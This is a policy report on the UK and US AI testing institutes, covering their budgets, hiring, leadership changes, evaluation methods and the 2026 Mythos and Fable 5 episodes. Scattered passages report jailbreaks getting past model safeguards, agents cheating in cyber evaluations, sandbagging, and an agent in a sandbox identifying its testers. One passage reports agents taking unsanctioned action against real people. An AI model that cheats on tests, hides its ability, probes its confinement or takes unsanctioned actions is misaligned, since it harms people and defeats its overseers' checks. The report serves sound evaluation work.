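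The £1.5 billion is the cost of the machines, not money AISI can spend, and AISI shares them with the rest of the country's researchers. The government presented the Edinburgh machine as a resource for scientists in all UK universities. AISI has priority access, but that term does not specify how many hours of computing time it gets. Developers are also unlikely to let anyone copy their most valuable models onto a university's computer, so these machines help most with open-weight models and AISI's own research.

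They are also not especially large by industry standards. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, while xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, began operating in 2024 with about 100,000 roughly comparable ones.

CAISI's computing power is much harder to estimate. If it spent the whole $5 million a year from its loan on rented chips, at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, it could keep about 230 running all year. That is enough to run large open-weight models and test them thoroughly, but only about a twenty-fourth as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

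The wider American government is also short of computing power. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported in April that Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, has been vocal about a gap in its AI supercomputing. Gil was talking about the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, not model testing. But his complaint suggests that CAISI would face competition for time on the national laboratories' machines, the obvious ones to borrow.

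Governments can also get computing power from AI companies. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than that, since they set the prices used to value them. The offer is a good deal for a lab that only uses the models, but AISI would have more reason to hesitate over such a gift because its job is to look for flaws in the donors' products.

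### How CAISI hires

A December 2025 vacancy is an example of how CAISI ordinarily hires. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes a post for a research scientist with expertise in evaluation methods, in Washington or San Francisco. The official title was "IT Specialist (AI)", which few researchers would think to search for. Applications were open from 4 to 29 December, but NIST didn't publish this notice until 19 December, more than halfway through that period.

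Candidates had to apply through USAJobs, the federal government's recruitment website. Résumés were limited to two pages, and reviewers would ignore anything after the second. To get credit for earlier work, applicants had to list the months and years of each job and the number of hours they had worked. CAISI also has a form for people interested in working there, but filling it in did not count as an application. Rules of this kind help to keep hiring fair, but they may put off researchers who have other job offers.

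The salary for this post was $120,579 to $195,200. Federal law capped most civil service salaries at the top figure in 2025, so CAISI could not have offered an outstanding candidate more even if it had the money. Research posts that leading American developers advertised that year often started at around $300,000, excluding any shares in the company. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the skills for testing and evaluation could easily earn more in the private sector.

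Federal law offers ways around the ordinary process, though each has a catch:

- Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates for occupations in short supply. It saves time but does not raise the pay.
- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone from a university or a non-profit for two years, with a possible extension to four. It does not cover companies, so an engineer at Google would have to resign first.
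- A special government employee can keep an outside job, but can work for the government on no more than 130 days in a year.
- A guest researcher works at NIST while another institution usually pays the salary.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers alongside ordinary federal hiring, so the centre does not rely on one route alone.

Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", fixed periods in government before they return to industry or academia. Someone who would not give up a high salary permanently might do so for two years, and people who have recently left a developer know how the newest models work. But the office must keep replacing staff who have only just learned how government works. Many will also hope to return to a company whose models they are testing, which gives them a reason not to antagonize it.

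Federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. A researcher who joins the government from OpenAI with shares in the company must normally sell them or stay away from work that affects it. Selling can be difficult because a private company's shares have no open market and the company may restrict sales. Staying away is also a problem in an office that deals with so few developers, because the researcher could not work on the models he or she knows best. Officials looking for a job at a company must also stay away from work that affects it.

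British institutions draw on the same small group of people. In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, over a role at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The chair of a parliamentary committee said questions remained about conflicts of interest. The agency does not test models, but AISI recruits from companies such as Anthropic and can expect the same questions.

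The December vacancy was also open only to US citizens, which ruled out the many foreign researchers at American AI companies, even permanent residents. Staff who need to see secret material must also get a security clearance, for which investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past. This often takes many months, during which a new employee can do only unclassified work.

### How AISI hires

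AISI's top salary is almost the same as CAISI's. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 notice for researchers who want to work on controlling future AI agents, says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the exchange rate above, £145,000 is about $194,500, or $700 less than the top of CAISI's range.

The British government pays AISI staff in an unusual way, by adding a "technical allowance" to their base salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605, in line with what a senior civil servant might earn, and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The allowance lets AISI pay nearly double without changing the pay scales for everybody else. It doesn't count towards the pension, for which the employer adds 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

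The same money buys more in London than in San Francisco, where some of CAISI's posts are. However, Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and can outbid AISI for staff, just as American developers outbid CAISI. Pay alone therefore cannot explain why AISI has so many more technical staff than CAISI.

The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service requirements. Candidates for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. This process resembles hiring at a technology company, and the institute doesn't require the rigid style of answer that civil service interviewers often expect.

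Security vetting limits what foreign recruits can do. Everyone needs a basic check before starting, and AISI strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. That check and the next level, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed vetting, the highest level AISI mentions, usually requires ten years. A researcher who moves from abroad can therefore test models almost at once but may wait years to see the most secret evidence about how attackers could use them.

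AISI has also lost senior staff. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer before she became Vice-Chair in September 2026. The interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had previously been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

The abolition of DSIT brought more uncertainty. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to assure peers that AISI would keep its momentum. In November 2026, AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles, although that may reflect the timing of the Budget as much as the reorganisation.

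### Cuts and changes of leader at CAISI

The American centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. That month, Fortune (2025) cited reports by Axios and Bloomberg that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune called the centre "effectively done for".

The institute survived, so this prediction was wrong. Transformer reports that the centre is still widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment research at OpenAI. But the threat alone probably did some harm, because the strongest staff usually have the best offers elsewhere and don't need to wait to see whether they will lose their jobs.

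In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If so, it sets a bad precedent for hiring. Only a few companies have built frontier models, so a centre that cannot hire from whichever of them is out of favour loses a good part of its potential staff.

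Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He was a more traditional choice, a scientist and administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. He resigned in July, after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* (Johnson) reported that the Commerce Department gave no details of the circumstances. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cited an official who said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary from the start. That would make his departure less dramatic, but it would also mean that CAISI had no permanent leader while he was director.

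Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been CAISI's acting director since then. He also directs NIST, a job he had started less than three weeks earlier, on 30 June. Commerce officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed news from The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might give CAISI's experts more say in decisions, but CAISI has only a few dozen staff, so three senior officials may be a large part of its management. The remaining staff would have an acting director who also has to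 run all of NIST.

### Is money or hiring the tighter limit?

Lack of money is currently the main limit on CAISI's hiring. The best evidence is that AISI has attracted more than 100 technical staff, though it offers about the same top pay as CAISI and also competes with rich developers. At the assumed $300,000 each, 100 people would cost CAISI three times what Congress gives it.

An American centre with AISI's budget might still recruit more slowly than AISI did. AISI can hire foreigners, but CAISI could not, at least for the post it advertised in December. AISI has also had steadier political support, which matters to people who are leaving secure jobs. A larger appropriation also would not raise the salary ceiling, because Congress would have to change the law to do that.

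If CAISI's budget rose a lot, hiring would soon limit it more than money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to put CAISI into law, believes that it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. At $300,000 a person, that would pay for 333 people, or about 167 if half of the money went on computing. AISI, the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, grew from one researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff by the time of DSIT's 2026 report, or at least 35 or so more each year. At that pace, CAISI would need almost four years to grow from 33 people to 167.

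The balance between money and staff at AISI has changed more than once. In 2023 it had money but no team. By 2026 it had a team, a flat budget and no technical vacancies, which suggests that money or permission to hire had become the constraint. The extra £120 million could make recruitment the main difficulty again, while the institute is settling into a new department and replacing several of its leaders.

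Computing power is the easiest resource to add quickly. A centre with an extra $5 million can rent chips within days, but it may take most of a year to find, hire and security-clear a specialist. More computing power would also let existing staff give each model more attempts at a task, which reduces the risk of underestimating what the model can do. But staff still have to design the tests and read the results, and a team of 16 testers would run out of time for this work long before it used up the extra computing power.

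## What does it take to evaluate one frontier model?

Three published reports suggest that CAISI needs between one and about five weeks to evaluate a newly released model. CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, but it cites a stock market value from 17 July, so the work took at least a month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared seven days after that model's release and covered only some of the usual tests. These figures exclude the time spent building the tests.

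### Getting the model and choosing the risks

Before testing a closed model, staff must agree with the developer on which version they will test, for how long, and with which safeguards off. This takes more time from senior staff and lawyers than from engineers. The choice of version can change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports stronger results from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI received after publishing its first findings on the model in April 2026. An evaluator with only a few days has to test whatever version it has, which may be weaker than the one customers get.

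Evaluators can download an open-weight model without negotiating for access, but they have to set it up and run it themselves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because that is the version Z.ai seems to serve to its customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that neither the compression nor CAISI's own settings had hurt the model's performance. A hurried team might skip such a check and mistake a faulty setup for a weak model.

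Evaluators must also decide what to test. AISI tests for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, for autonomy, and for how well safeguards work. Each subject needs its own specialists, and some nuclear and biological questions need secret knowledge held by national laboratories. Dropping whole subjects is the easiest way to save time, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber-attacks.

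### Building tasks and timing people

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each challenge tests a particular skill. A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. As of May 2026, AISI had only two ranges. The better known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers on four connected networks. Building a range requires people who know how real attacks unfold, and they must make sure that it has a solution and no unintended shortcut.

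A model's score on a task is more informative if evaluators know how hard the task is for a person. AISI therefore timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its "narrow" cyber suite, which tests separate skills, and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. These human baselines are weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Timing one expert on each would take at least 48 hours, and one expert per task is too few for a reliable baseline. AISI also needs the same experts to design new tests.

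None of this work fits into the days between a model's arrival and its release. If a suitable task isn't ready by then, evaluators must use an easier one or rely on an estimate of its difficulty.

### Elicitation and repeated runs

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes choosing the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model act, see the result and act again. Small choices can affect scores. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends.

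The biggest choice is the computing budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow suite when it compares models over time, but up to 100 million per attempt at a range. Ten attempts can therefore use a billion tokens, which would cost at most $3,480 at the $3.48 per million that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro's output, according to CAISI. The best closed models cost more, and AISI's published comparison on "The Last Ones" includes nine models. AISI gave the two oldest only 10 million tokens per attempt to save computing.

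Evaluators have to repeat each test because the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. AISI averaged five runs for recent models on its capture-the-flag challenges, and ten for Mythos Preview on the range. Fewer runs make the result less certain, but a smaller token budget is worse because it biases the result.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of everything an agent wrote, every tool it used and every result it got back. An evaluator who looks only at the pass rate, and not at the transcripts, won't know whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke. They also won't know whether an agent passed by cheating, for instance by finding a published solution. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

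Reading evaluation transcripts takes a lot of staff time. AISI's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. A specialist who reads a page a minute would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read 1,000 transcripts of 30 pages each from a single set of tests.

CAISI concluded that it could not read every transcript by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which language models search the transcripts for suspicious passages. People still have to check the passages the model flags and a sample of what it doesn't flag. The second check is tempting to skip when time is short, because the results look complete without it.

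### Testing the safeguards

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different setups. CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on versions without "system-level" safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. It tested safeguards on models as the public gets them. Removing system-level safeguards doesn't remove any tendency to refuse that a model learned in training, so CAISI may have underestimated what the models could do.

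Testing a model's safeguards only with clearly malicious requests can make it seem much safer than it is, as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyber-attacks. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and used the most effective one, but the model still refused most requests. However, it never refused when CAISI set it ten practical tasks in writing code to exploit software flaws, without any malicious framing.

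Scoring such tests also takes specialist knowledge. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. The test is therefore quick to run, but a model could do badly on it by giving detailed but nonsensical answers. Finding a weakness in a well-protected closed model can be a research project in itself. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for attacking the best defended systems with "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

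### Reporting the results

The developer needs the exact prompts and transcripts so its engineers can reproduce and fix a fault. A minister needs to know what a result means for the country and how sure the evaluators are. The evaluators therefore have to write up the same evidence more than once, and check each version for details that would help an attacker. Much of this reporting is private, so outsiders can't tell how long it takes.

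The public version for Mythos Preview was short and practical. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. For Kimi K3, the two institutes labelled their findings "preliminary" and updated the page three weeks later. Publishing preliminary findings is a reasonable way to save time, provided ministers and journalists remember that they are preliminary.

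### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results of the first round, from April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", an attack that starts with surveying a company's network and ends with control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

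| | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April the model got stuck on that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial ones.

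Ten attempts are too few for these two scores alone to show that the newer version was better. Standard 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" does make a real improvement more likely.

Even the lower score matters for security. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in AISI's range. In real life they often do, since a security team that notices the first attempt may block the rest.

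AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and it already has access to the network. The test range had no defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to success, which a real network may not have. So AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The test also did not measure how easily the model could get into the network.

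Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities. Some point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. AISI's results partly support the claim that the models match, since GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as the April version of Mythos had. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about ability, because attackers also need access and a motive, and the public version of a model has safeguards that evaluators switch off.

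By late July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Moonshot planned to make K3 available for anyone to download within days.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to find out how far it was behind American ones. That question calls for a broader and shallower test than AISI's. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five subjects and compared the model with three American ones. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved:

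| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
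| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4's cyber score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred the results for the rest. The score for GPT-5.4 mini is missing because of a technical problem.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI then found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each subject equal weight.

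On the scale CAISI used, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. So if DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about three times in four. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the leading models.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 did almost as well as the leaders on public mathematics and science questions, but much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which no developer should have been able to train on. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The scores could mean that DeepSeek V4 saw the public questions in training, or that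 those questions have become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

CAISI's other tasks include defending American technology abroad, so it had reason to guard against suspicion of bias. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. It also reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared cost. In 2025 CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

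### What reduces the work

Shared software probably saves the most time. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for setting up tests, connecting models to tools, scoring answers and keeping logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reports that two non-profit evaluators have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research replaced its own software with it after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on it. CAISI, which has a few dozen staff, also uses Inspect, so it didn't have to write its own toolkit.

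Evaluators who use Inspect still need engineers to provide a safe place to run untrusted code, a record of every request to a developer's model, and enough chips to host large open-weight models. AISI published a guide to this work in June 2026 because teams had been solving the same problems from scratch.

Automated grading also saves labour. A program can check whether an agent retrieved the right flag, and a language model can mark short written answers. Language models make marking mistakes, so someone must compare a sample of their marks with an expert's, but the expert might read dozens of answers instead of thousands.

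Evaluators can also save time and money by stopping a test once the answer is clear. AISI released a free tool for this because evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while developers leave less time for them, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. *Knowing When to Stop* describes one such method, which removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned attempts in an evaluation (200 questions, ten attempts each) and reached equivalent conclusions. The method stops less readily with weak models, for which a rare success may be the most important result.

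Reusable tests lose their value if the answers leak into training data. NIST's new testbed, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), addresses this by keeping the test data private. Data owners supply a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST (2026) runs the tests and publishes the scores. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but it launched AITE in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model.

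AITE will do little for national security testing in the near term. In its first tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The part of NIST that runs it is separate from CAISI. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results from so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. But the same design would suit tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators have even more reason to keep those questions private.

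### What increases the work

Tests quickly become outdated. CAISI used eight benchmarks to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, and had replaced four of them by the time it published its DeepSeek V4 results in May. One of the four was MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test on which all seven models in the December comparison had scored between 85% and 91%. The three mathematics tests in the table above now have the same problem, with every score at 90% or more.

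AISI is also running out of hard cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the narrow suite on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate how long a task the best models can handle, so it keeps the limit to make its measurements comparable. Measuring the models' full ability requires harder tests, and AISI is now working on ranges with active defenders. These will be more realistic, but someone also has to build and maintain the defences.

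A model may also notice that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox meant to isolate it from outside systems. Despite AISI's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Evaluators must therefore remove clues that could reveal a test, and test for sandbagging separately.

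Evaluators must also contain the agent they are testing. AISI changed its security after agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Realistic tests often need working tools and network connections, each of which evaluators must secure and monitor.

Longer tasks add to all of this because an agent that works for hours leaves a longer transcript and has more opportunities to cheat or do something its testers never asked for. In autumn 2026, AISI introduced another free tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely. Such tools help a small team keep up, but the same few specialists still have to make the final judgement about odd passages.

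### Testing for other agencies

CAISI's specialists also help other parts of government choose AI systems. Its March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI models. CAISI is to select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that CAISI will help write guidelines for testing models before agencies adopt them and develop tools for measuring how well they work afterwards.

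Unlike the tests for Mythos Preview, these tests measure whether a model summarises an agency's documents accurately and keeps its data secure. The results depend on the agency's documents and habits. Benchmarks for hacking or nerve agents are little help here, so CAISI needs many new tasks, though it can reuse its methods and software. The work is useful and the Action Plan called for it, but NIST announced no extra money or staff for it.

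## How do small teams cope when a crisis comes?

A full evaluation takes weeks, but in the crises of 2026 officials wanted answers within days. CAISI and AISI coped by using existing agreements and tools, relying on developers' evidence, and asking narrower questions. In the United States, senior officials also made the biggest decisions with little apparent regard for the testers' findings.

### Mythos Preview, April to June

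Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to find and fix software flaws. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury and warned them of the cyber risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They could meet so quickly partly because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the Treasury meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

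AISI published its test results, described in the previous section, within ten days of the announcement. On 14 April, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability, but Reuters could not confirm it. Politico also reported that staff of at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings from Anthropic, so Congress was getting at least some of its information from the developer.

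Any such testing was politically awkward because Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted assurances that its models would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. A federal judge blocked Trump's instruction in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

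On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By then the Treasury and other agencies wanted their own access to the model, Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported. A White House official said the government would need a technical evaluation period before using any such technology. The Straits Times' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear* reported that officials in Canada and Britain had also met bankers about the threat.

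The American response slowed after this fast start. Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was not moving quickly enough to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. The two also disagreed over who was responsible for what, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). The White House postponed an executive order on AI again on 21 May, and Trump signed it on 2 June.

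The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, easily confused with CAISI) helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It had one of the most obvious uses for the model but was among the last agencies to get it. CISA received full access only around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At that time, agencies' technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

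Senior officials had not yet decided who should have the model or who was in charge. More testers would not have solved this problem, because AISI had by mid-April published evidence of what the model could do, and anyone in Washington could read it.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. AISI and the US government had both tested the models before launch, according to *Anthropic Response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspension* (2026), a blog's unofficial version of a company statement. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in the days before it went offline.

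Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was the first time the US government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts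 it*.

Accounts differ on how much CAISI contributed to the decision. The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations mattered little. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when both models were already offline.

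Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied some facts and others decided how to respond. The process also had few formal steps at which a technical objection could have stopped the order. Kessler's bureau used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place.

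Even the reason for the ban is disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the letter was not public and that a security researcher who saw Amazon's work called it defensive research. A single-source report suggested that officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with it. A test of Fable 5's safeguards checks what the model refuses to do, so it could not have settled a concern about who has access to Mythos.

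### How the government lifted the ban

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account. The company first checked whether Amazon's technique had produced anything that other models could not. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

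Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to the company, it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If that is accurate, CAISI thought well even of the safeguards that were in place when the government imposed the ban. But the description comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it. The company does not say how many attempts CAISI made, how long it spent or how often it got past the safeguards, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the retest was.

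On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the service the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* points out that Anthropic had by then both improved its safeguards and offered the government more early access to future models, so it is unclear whether test results or concessions did more to end the ban.

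Hoefer describes two ways for a government to decide which models to restrict, which require very different amounts of work. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not, so they have to keep track of what all those other tools can do. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict a model if it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market, so one convincing demonstration is enough to decide.

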